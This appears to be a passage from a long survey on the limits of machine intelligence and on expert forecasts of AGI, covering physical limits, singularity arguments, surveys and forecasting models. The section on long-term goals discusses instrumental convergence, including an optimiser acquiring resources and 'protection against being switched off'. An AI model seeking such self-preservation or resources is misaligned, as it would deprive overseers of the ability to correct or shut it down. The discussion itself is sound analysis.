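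A machine also isn't limited to the 20 watts a brain uses. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. A machine can also be much larger than a brain. A fast nerve signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross the brain, and light travels 450 km in that time. A machine the size of a small country could therefore exchange signals between its furthest parts about as quickly as a brain does, though a chip doing a billion steps a second would go through about 1.5 million steps before each signal arrived.

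### More operations, but how much more ability?

Physics evidently allows far more operations per second than the human brain performs, but that doesn't mean ability can increase by as much. A chess player has around 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that checks every possibility must do about 35 times as much work to look one move further ahead. With seven million times as much computing, it could look only four or five moves further, counting each player's moves separately.

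Chess programs became strong by ignoring most possibilities and judging the rest well. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that brute-force search fails on almost all problems except toy ones, and that the gains come from searching more cleverly. But any competent adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so extra computing adds nothing there. The Landauer calculation cannot show whether science has room for improvement, as chess did, or a ceiling that people can already reach, as noughts and crosses does.

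Complexity theory studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. For many scheduling and routing problems, no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Suppose a solver must try all $2^{200}$ combinations in a puzzle with 200 yes-or-no choices, at one step each. A one-kilogram computer running at Bremermann's limit would need about 375 years. With 300 choices, it would need more than $10^{32}$ years.

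These are worst cases, and a good approximation is often much easier to find. A delivery company is usually happy with a route a few per cent longer than the shortest one. Assuming no shortcut exists, complexity theory therefore rules out a mind that solves every such puzzle exactly, but it rules out few useful services.

Logic sets limits that no amount of computing can overcome. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic, and could be listed by a computer, then some true statements about numbers can't be proved from it. A mature mind could still settle many individual cases, including ones people have failed to settle for centuries, but it could not have a method that settles them all.

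### Measurements and experiments

A mind can know only what its evidence supports. Instruments have finite precision, some things are impossible to observe, and thinking harder doesn't recover information that nobody recorded. This limits control as well as prediction, since one can't steer a system precisely without knowing its state.

Experiments take time. A fast computer can replace some of them with simulations, but Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough over long periods. Suppose a question about ageing takes ten successive trials of two years each. A mind that thought infinitely fast would still need 20 years to run them all. If it could tell in advance that eight would fail, it would need four years. Better judgement about what to test could save more time than faster thinking, but each remaining trial would still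 take two years.

The same delay affects recursive self-improvement. An AI might design a better chip in an afternoon, but people or machines then have to build a factory line and test the chip. Genewein and colleagues expect such steps to dampen self-improvement, but they don't say by how much.

### Advantages that grow with hardware

Within these limits, digital minds have several advantages over brains, and Genewein and colleagues argue that the gap widens as computers improve.

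| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Fast input and output | Taking in several books in seconds, as language models already do |
| Fast processing | Finishing the same thinking sooner, or following more lines of thought at once |
| Large memory | Keeping far more material in mind and recalling it exactly |
| Exact copying | Starting, stopping and restoring copies that know everything the original knew |
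| Shared experience | Learning directly from what other copies have done |
| Changing machines | Moving to better hardware without starting again |

The ability to copy artificial researchers may matter most. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but starting 18 times as many copies of an artificial researcher would take hours if the computers were available, or weeks if somebody had to install them.

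If a thousand copies of an AI system each spent a day on a different building site and shared their experience, each could have a thousand days of experience by the evening. The gain might be smaller, because many of the days would be alike and because watching a record of someone else's decisions can be a poor way to learn how to decide.

Digital machines also have drawbacks. Analogue hardware, which computes with continuous physical quantities, could use less energy, but its state is much harder to copy exactly. Genewein and colleagues also report N. Lawrence's argument that people form deep, compact ideas partly because they can communicate only slowly. A machine that can transmit everything may have less need to work out what is essential. The objection seems weak for a mature mind, which could restrict its own communication if that helped it think.

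### What the limits leave undecided

Simulating a whole human brain is a good test of how much we can learn from these limits. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, energy is no obstacle. But he estimated what it takes to match a brain's abilities, and copying a particular person's brain might require far more detail, perhaps more than any instrument could measure. No known law settles whether it can be done. Genewein and colleagues make the same concession about simulating a brain and restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity as they do about curing ageing.

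## Philosophical arguments and thought experiments

The known limits rule out very little, and tests cover only present systems, which are far from mature minds. Philosophers and some AI researchers try to fill this gap with arguments. They make assumptions about a mature mind and work out what follows. Nobody has observed such a mind, so observation can't correct their mistakes, and their conclusions depend almost entirely on their assumptions.

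### Three anchors

*More Is Different for AI* (Steinhardt, 2022), a series of blog posts by a machine-learning researcher, defends philosophical arguments and thought experiments to people who would rather run experiments. It takes its title from a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind, and it applies that idea to AI. A large enough lump of uranium, for instance, starts a chain reaction, while a small one does not. In AI, GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* reports that some apparent jumps in ability vanish under a different metric. An ability that grew gradually can still surprise people, though. If later systems keep differing in kind from earlier ones, anyone who only extends trends will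 keep failing to anticipate some of those differences.

In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) recommends using several "anchors", his word for reference classes. The obvious anchor is present models, which researchers can test as often as they like. Steinhardt thinks well-chosen experiments on them reveal a lot about later systems. But researchers can't use present models to study abilities that only later models will have.

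Humans are another anchor for forecasts. A forecaster can list what people do well and present models do badly, such as remembering what happened last week, and expect later systems to do it well too. The list doesn't show when this will happen, and using it can lead the forecaster to assume that machines will resemble people in everything else. Steinhardt calls the record of such comparisons mixed at best. A commenter on his essay disagrees, and credits the comparison with brains for the correct prediction that AI would come from neural networks and need a long education. Another commenter points out that changes to an image too small for a person to see can make a network badly misjudge it. This difference between people and networks may be one of degree, since people shown altered images that look like pure noise can classify them better than chance.

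The remaining anchor is an ideal optimiser, an imaginary agent that always finds the best way to get what it wants. In Bostrom's well-known example, an AI with the job of making paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. Steinhardt values this anchor because it is independent of the other two and can reveal problems that they hide. But it leaves out almost everything researchers know about neural networks, including that they often generalise in natural ways and change smoothly during training. He thinks relying on it too heavily makes people too pessimistic. Early thought experiments also imagined one AI far ahead of all other technology, whereas he expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities.

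In *Anchor weights for ML*, Steinhardt weights several kinds of evidence as guides to future AI. Present models get 4, complex systems (a broad class that includes economies and ecosystems) get 3, thought experiments get 2, and humans get 0.3 because they are a single example. The weights are personal judgements, and a commenter objects that they mean little without a particular question, since future AI will probably resemble people in some ways and not in others.

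### Would a mature mind pursue long-term goals?

A frontier model works towards whatever goal its user sets, and the tasks it can finish have grown from minutes to many hours. Extrapolating from this suggests that a mature mind would carry out a decades-long plan if asked, and otherwise want nothing in particular. This extrapolation is weak because it relies on models that developers freeze after training. Steinhardt imagines an agent that instead does most of its learning on the job. Its behaviour might then depend less on what developers rewarded and more on whatever drives it happened to have, such as a drive to gather information. He thinks this change could come suddenly, because a model learns much faster from its context than from training.

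People do pursue goals for decades, but the commenters on his essay disagree about why. One separates built-in drives from goals that people adopt as a means to something else. For example, a woman may want to stay alive because she loves being alive, or because she wants to finish her novel. Evolution gave people their drives, whereas an AI would get its drives from its designers, perhaps by accident, and could be very capable without any desire for revenge or fairness. Another replies that people learn because they are curious and want to influence their surroundings. If so, any mind that learned as well as people do would need those drives too. People also have many goals at once, and some, like eating, stop motivating them once satisfied.

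For an ideal optimiser, we can calculate when it is worth gathering resources first. Suppose its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it has a machine that makes one box a day. It could stop production for ten days to build a second machine. After 14 days, it would have 8 boxes instead of 14, but after 100 days it would have 180 instead of 100. The second machine is worth building if the optimiser has more than 20 days. The same reasoning applies to money, computers and protection against being switched off, which are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.

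But the calculation assumes a long horizon. An equally perfect optimiser that cared only about the next two weeks would never build the extra machine. The paperclip story therefore shows what a mind with a long-term goal would tend to do, but it doesn't show whether a mature mind would have such a goal.

All three anchors suggest that a mature mind could follow a plan for decades. They differ on whether it would have one overriding goal, many competing goals, or only borrowed ones. Steinhardt also doubts that the word "goal" will fit real systems neatly. It seems reasonable to be fairly confident that a mature mind could carry out such a plan, but much less confident about what would motivate it.

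### From AI to AI+ to AI++

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues from numbered premises so that critics have to say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as the average human, which is close to AGI. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

1. Barring defeaters, people will build AI before long.
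2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate ban. Chalmers doesn't count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because his conclusion would then be only that AI++ will arrive unless something prevents it.

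Chalmers gives two reasons for believing the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, and he expects people to be able to simulate it one day. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who have foresight should be able to produce it faster. He accepts that evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complicated to repeat, but thinks the argument still makes a reasonable case.

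The next premise depends on the method that produces AI being extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Chalmers notes that human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because having better sex doesn't lead to more intelligent children. Simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent either, though one could run the simulation faster or modify it. Machine learning is a better candidate, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

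That part of the argument looks stronger now than in 2010. The general method behind GPT-4 has since produced much better models, and game programs kept improving after they matched the best human players. An opponent could still hold that human intelligence in general is at or near a maximum, or that people can't build anything more intelligent. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible, but he offers no proof against them.

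The step to AI++ relies on recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. If people can build a machine that designs machines better than they do, that machine should be able to design one better than itself, and the next machine can do the same. Chalmers says the crucial assumption is the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

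If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. If the gains start at 10% but halve with each generation, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began.

The generations could also get shorter. If the first takes two years and each machine works twice as fast as its predecessor, the total time is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

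for an infinite number of generations. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but thinks the process might still push speed and intelligence to the limits of what is physically possible. In that case the argument would lead to a mature mind as well as to AI++.

### The weight on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the claim that they would then become many times more intelligent at an accelerating pace. He thinks this claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that showing it is consistent with the laws of physics isn't nearly enough.

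He argues partly against a formula from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which intelligence improves at a rate equal to design effort divided by difficulty. In the table, design effort is proportional to the machine's own intelligence $I$, and every machine starts at $I=1$ and initially gains one unit of intelligence a year. The machines differ only in how the difficulty of further improvement changes.

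| Difficulty of further improvement | Rate of improvement | Time to become 1,000 times as intelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to intelligence | $I^2$ | Just under 1 year |
| Stays the same | $I$ | 7 years |
| Rises with the square root of intelligence | $\sqrt{I}$ | 61 years |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | $1$ | 999 years |

The predicted growth therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption about difficulty. Bostrom uses the top row to get his most explosive growth, and supports it by supposing that capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, because the research needed to keep up Moore's law rose 18-fold.

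Thorstad is equally unimpressed by the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had pointed out that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad raises two objections, and both seem right. The first is that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. The second is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

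Thorstad expects research to get harder mainly because researchers make the easy discoveries first. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish are the deep, wary ones. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s.

Bottlenecks are a separate problem, and they already limit what AI adds to software development. If a program can speed up nine-tenths of its work without limit but can't speed up the rest, it can never run more than ten times as fast. Better hardware also still requires new mines and factories.

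He also doubts that intelligence keeps pace with computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. It is fair to ask what growth in intelligence means, but his own argument also needs a definition, because intelligence has no natural unit. Chalmers concedes that a process that explodes on one scale may not explode on another, such as a logarithmic one.

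Thorstad warns about extrapolation using the example of a 1960 population model that fitted the past well but implied an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion people.

### Replies to the sceptics

Harder discoveries don't necessarily slow progress, because the number of researchers may grow too. Thorstad compares discoveries to fish caught from a pond, but it would matter a great deal if each discovery could also add researchers.

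In his own figures for chips, transistor counts doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, at one doubling every two years, while the research effort needed per doubling rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore made the next one about 14% harder on average. If the researchers had been programs, and each doubling had allowed companies to run twice as many of them, research effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty, and each doubling would have taken about 43% less time than the one before. The calculation leaves out factories and every other bottleneck, and it is about transistors rather than intelligence. Still, it shows that falling research productivity alone doesn't refute the argument for an intelligence explosion.

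*Rebooting the singularity*, a paper Tom Davidson co-wrote, defends the singularity hypothesis partly by separating a strong version, which involves very fast growth, from a weaker one. It argues that the weak version is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. It also offers a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

Such models depend heavily on a number $r$, roughly how many times performance doubles when total research effort doubles. If research effort grows in step with performance, progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1 and slows when it is below. The figures for chips imply an $r$ of about 5. For linear programming, a standard method for planning problems, estimates mentioned in a discussion of the draft are about 1.1 and 1.7, depending on the statistical method, with a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42 that includes both acceleration and slowdown. Nobody knows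 which would apply to systems much more advanced than today's. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate put the present loop below the level at which it could sustain itself.

The same discussion raises the question of whether a thousand copies of one researcher are worth a thousand different researchers. A critic thinks a company staffed entirely by copies of a talented engineer called Ava would share all her blind spots and fall into groupthink. One of the paper's authors replies that a company has to accept weaker candidates as it hires more people, whereas every copy would be as good as Ava and could retrain for other work. The critic's point gets stronger as the number of copies grows, though a developer could presumably train several different kinds of researcher.

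Another philosophical paper, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, takes a middle position. It considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities enough to matter for safety. This seems about right. Thorstad has shown that the case for a thousandfold explosion is weak, but his objections have less force against a tenfold improvement, which needs much less sustained growth.

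### Testing ideas on near cases

An older dispute about method underlies these disagreements. In a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, Robin Hanson argued that it is far too easy to invent a concept that seems to make sense of a distant case, because nothing in a distant case can show that the concept is useless. He wanted people to test their abstractions on near cases, where there is plenty of data, and then apply only the successful ones to distant cases. For Bostrom's "difficulty", that would mean checking whether anybody had measured it in ordinary research projects and whether it had predicted anything that economists didn't already know.

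Yudkowsky replied that several ideas can fit the near cases equally well but lead to different predictions about the far one. For example, Moore's law could mean that computing speed doubles every two years, or that it doubles after every two years of work by the designers. Both versions fit the record of human designers, so more data of that kind can't show which to use once machines do the designing. One has to think about the deeper structure that produced the trend. Yudkowsky accepted that such reasoning was much better suited to broad qualitative predictions than to precise ones.

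The atomic bomb supports both men's arguments. Anyone who predicted from the history of explosives in 1938 would have missed it, while physicists who understood nuclear fission could see that a chain reaction might be possible. Before applying this idea to a bomb that nobody had built, they tested it on a closely related case. In 1939 they measured in the laboratory how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases, and found that there were enough to sustain a reaction.

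This suggests that Hanson's rule should apply to the concepts in an argument rather than to its conclusion. Reasoning from deeper structure can legitimately lead to an unprecedented conclusion, provided that people have checked the concepts it relies on. The proportionality thesis does poorly by that standard, because nobody has measured it over more than a short range. Estimates of $r$ provide some evidence, but they are based on research done by people, mostly on technologies other than AI.

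### Easy and hard predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares make a related distinction between hard and easy predictions in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube in hot water will end up, but it is easy to predict that the ice will melt. A chess beginner playing a top program can't predict its moves but can predict that she will lose. They think it is hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive, but easy to predict that building it with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

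The distinction is sound, and it explains how someone can know how a process will end while knowing almost none of its details. But it can't be used to identify which predictions are easy. People have seen many ice cubes melt and many chess programs win, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. Physicists also agree about what will happen to the ice, while AI researchers disagree sharply about the danger from superintelligence. Anyone who calls a prediction easy is claiming to understand the process well enough to ignore the details, and the critics deny that anyone understands superintelligence that well.

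Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly reply that novelty alone doesn't make an outcome unpredictable. An ice sculpture will melt whatever its shape, even if nobody has carved that shape before. A better test is whether a prediction still holds when the details change. A mature mind would beat every human at chess on any plausible account of how it worked, because programs can do that already. Predictions of the speed of an intelligence explosion fail the test badly, since changing one assumption in the table above changes the estimate from a year to a millennium. Predictions of what a mature mind would want also seem to fail it, because the three anchors lead to such different answers.

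### What an argument can establish

Philosophical arguments are best at showing that something is possible, because one example is enough. Human brains, for instance, show that human-level intelligence is possible. But many possible things never happen. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a programmer in a basement reaches superintelligence through a single clever insight, and Thorstad rightly says that moving from "bare possibility" to scientific plausibility requires evidence.

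Arguments can also support conditional tendencies. For example, if a capable agent has a long-term goal, it will usually find resources useful. This would hold even for a system with a design that nobody has thought of yet, which is an advantage over extrapolating from language models. But it applies only to capable agents with long-term goals, and it allows exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

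The probability of Chalmers's conclusion depends on how likely a reader finds his premises, so two readers can follow his argument correctly and reach different figures. Suppose one reader gives the first premise a 90% chance, the second 80% if the first is true, and the third 70% if both are. She should then give AI++ at least a 50% chance. A reader who has read Thorstad might accept the first figure but prefer 60% and 20% for the others, and the same calculation gives a minimum of about 11%.

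Dates are no easier to derive, because a premise about extending a method does not establish how long the extension will take. Chalmers used centuries where other writers had used decades, which is more cautious but has the same problem. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, and he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. He based these estimates on his judgement of the field's history.

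Rapid growth in one ability does not guarantee growth in others, which makes particular abilities harder to predict. Chalmers distinguishes a capacity that amplifies itself, as programming ability might if better programmers wrote programs that programmed better still, from the capacity we care about. An explosion in the first leads to an explosion in the second only if the two are connected, or if the system can at least design others that have the second. Chalmers finds this more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. He also suspects that some measures of intelligence would correlate better with skill in calculation than with wisdom. A mind could therefore reach the limit of programming ability and still have poor judgment about what to build.

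## Expert forecasts and their record

Philosophical premises don't supply dates, so people who want a date usually ask experts. A researcher can weigh tests, trends and arguments, along with things she has noticed at work but never written down. She then has to turn these into a year or a percentage, which looks more exact than the reasoning behind it.

### When experts expect human-level AI

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, summarises the latest results, released in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's dates for AGI. The website Metaculus combines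 forecasts that anyone can submit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives the Metaculus date for AGI.

| Forecasters | When they answered | What has to arrive | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
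| Researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters (same panel) | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AI that meets the site's own criteria | About 2033 |

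The two dates from AI Impacts are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also take over every occupation. The date for occupations, 2098, should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, 2042. AI Impacts assigns most of its questions at random, so differences between the respondents probably don't explain the 56-year gap. Its researchers don't know the cause, though they suspect that the wording contributes.

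Definitions are easy to mix up even for specialists. Sarma and colleagues at one point describe the AI Impacts result using a much easier definition from another survey, which asked only for machines that match a typical human in most professions. (Language models drafted most of their review, and its human authors checked and revised the text.)

To count as AGI, a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the panel's median year of 2050 assumes that they will. Someone with exactly these views would therefore give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

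The experts are also predicting what the panel will say, and the panel may be wrong. An expert may be sure that 30% of the panel will call progress "rapid" in 2030 without thinking that rapid progress has a 30% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after readers noticed that it had misdescribed a question of this kind.

Metaculus, by contrast, needs criteria that anyone can use to check whether a forecast came true. These criteria make the target narrower and probably easier to reach, which Sarma and colleagues think makes the predicted dates earlier.

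Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, heard from 10%, and used 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods argues that bias from who responds is probably small, and that some of it makes the forecast dates later. In 2023, for example, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Even so, AI Impacts recommends treating all its forecasts as rough estimates.

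Some surveys ask whether current methods will lead to AGI. In one, published in March 2025 by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. People who hold this view may still expect AGI soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers in which 52% said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough and 66% said that it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 19 of them must have held both views. The sample is small, and the source is a news site's account of another news site's poll.

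### What they expect afterwards

Nearly all these questions are about when AI will reach a level defined by human work. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, also asked what would happen next. In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty.

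| Group | Responses | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at conferences on AGI | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 | 10% | 75% |

Three of the four groups gave answers much lower than the 75% often cited as the view of the field, and the most cited authors put the probability at 50%. People from the AGI conferences, who had attended because they took the prospect seriously, supplied 42% of the responses. If each group had equal weight, the average of the medians would be 64%.

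AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2022, and the median answer was a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. The poll that Playtech describes asked separately when artificial superintelligence (ASI) would arrive. About 6% of respondents said it already existed, 21% expected it in six to ten years, and 13% thought it might take more than 25 years.

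METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters about the speed of AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which an international group of scientists wrote for governments, gives some of the results. The median expert saw a 20% chance that six years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, would fit into two of the next few years. The superforecasters' median was 8%. The report also gives an 18% chance of this speedup if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. That figure presumably comes from the superforecasters, since the experts were already at 20% without this condition.

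Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities. The researchers agreed that recursive self-improvement was possible but disagreed about when to expect it, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers may be less sceptical because they know more from working with unreleased systems, or because they have persuaded one another. We can't tell from interviews which explanation is right.

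Even the boldest of these questions stops at machines that are much better than people. Nobody asked how much better machines could eventually get.

### A forecast built from three trends

Survey respondents rarely show how they arrived at a date. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, publishes its model and the guesses that go into it. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

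The group originally extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon. To get a date, it had to guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. Nobody knows whether that is a month or a century, or whether any finite length would be enough. Kokotajlo estimates that the horizon doubles every four months. At that rate, raising the requirement from one work-month to a hundred work-years delays the forecast date by nearly three and a half years. The date also depends heavily on whether the doublings get faster.

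In 2026 the group added two trends. One is the leading AI developer's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. For each trend, the model uses the forecasters' assumptions to calculate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need and when developers will have it. The forecasters average the three results, giving uplift the most weight, then adjust the average by hand for anything they think the model leaves out.

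A simplified version of the uplift method fits in one line. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the group assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift is $U$ now and has to reach $U^*$, and the excess doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U-1}.$$

Kokotajlo estimates a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The table changes one estimate at a time.

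| Assumption | Months until the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 |
| Target of 32 | 25 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 |

The target, which was the worst problem with time horizons, now hardly matters. The doubling time and the present uplift matter a great deal, but the evidence for both is poor. An internal survey at Anthropic put uplift at 4, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its result was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Staff may also misjudge their own uplift in surveys. Sarma and colleagues note that in the trial where AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower, the developers believed they had become 20% faster.

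Kokotajlo was struck that he got almost the same date from all three trends. But he chose the inputs for all three himself, and the group concedes that its members may have unintentionally favoured numbers that confirmed what they already believed. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

The model also estimates when superintelligence would follow. Until 2026 it left out the time developers need to retrain an AI system after finding a better algorithm, so it overstated the chance of very fast progress. The group corrected this but expects that other omissions remain.

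### Scenarios

Another approach is to describe several futures without choosing between them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress could plausibly slow or level off by 2030, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply because AI speeds up AI research. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts in this way. A defence ministry does something similar when it prepares for some attacks that it considers unlikely, because being unprepared would be disastrous.

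A scenario can also follow a single path in detail. *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, traces how AI might come to automate AI research. Readers can check its details against events, but each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

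### How past forecasts have done

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI until it arrives, but we can learn about forecasters from their older predictions. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of these and, as Sarma and colleagues report, could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from ones that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were writing.

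Not every group of experts has followed that habit. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of those who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. The experts surveyed by AI Impacts haven't followed it either. Their median forecast was 45 years ahead in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used almost the same questions as the earlier rounds, so new wording can't explain the change. A date that moves 12 years in a single year had little basis to begin with, and the present one may be no better founded.

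Experts have also struggled to predict which methods would work. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, allowing multiple answers. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Only 40% chose artificial neural networks, on which every frontier model now depends.

On short-term questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel has recently been too cautious. It expected a best score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but a model reached 33%. The benchmark's problem sets change over time, so the two figures may not refer to the same problems. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. METR had measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

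The same experts gave even odds that the horizon would reach 8 hours by 2030. That is only 1.4 doublings beyond METR's measurement, or about six months at a doubling time of 131 days. This evidence makes it reasonable to move the panel's date for AGI somewhat earlier, but how much earlier is unclear, because the panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation and the misses were all in software.

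*AI 2027* has erred in the other direction. Its authors first estimated that real progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. After dropping some older predictions from the comparison, they raised the estimate to 70 to 90%, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. The scenario correctly predicted that AI would take over much of the coding in early 2026. It also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this. Although the authors graded their own work, the scenario, which many readers thought absurdly fast, has so far been wrong by less than most forecasts that were too slow.

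### From two years to thirty

If events run at 75% of the predicted pace, an event forecast for two years from now arrives eight months late, and one forecast for thirty years from now arrives ten years late. Such a forecast would still be useful. But the calculation assumes that the error stays proportional, which a two-year record can't test. People have done most of the research so far, while the later chapters of *AI 2027* depend on how fast research goes when AI does it.

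Long forecasts also take a long time to check, and a single result may be only weak evidence about which forecaster to trust. The median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2022. Suppose someone else had given it 1%. It didn't arrive, so after ten years of waiting, a person who had trusted the two equally should trust the second only slightly more, by 52 to 48.

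Skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over either. Sarma and colleagues point to a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts debated the risks of AI for months and still disagreed substantially. Nobody has evidence on whether the superforecasters' greater knowledge of forecasting or the experts' greater knowledge of AI matters more here.

A good short-term record counts against anyone who predicted that progress would have stalled by now, but it is little help in choosing between the forecasts of two people who agree about 2028 and disagree about 2050.

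### Why researchers disagree

Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to whether present methods are enough to reach human-level ability, how fast ability would grow after that, and how quickly the economy would adopt it. The last issue explains some apparent conflicts between forecasts. If adoption is slow, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

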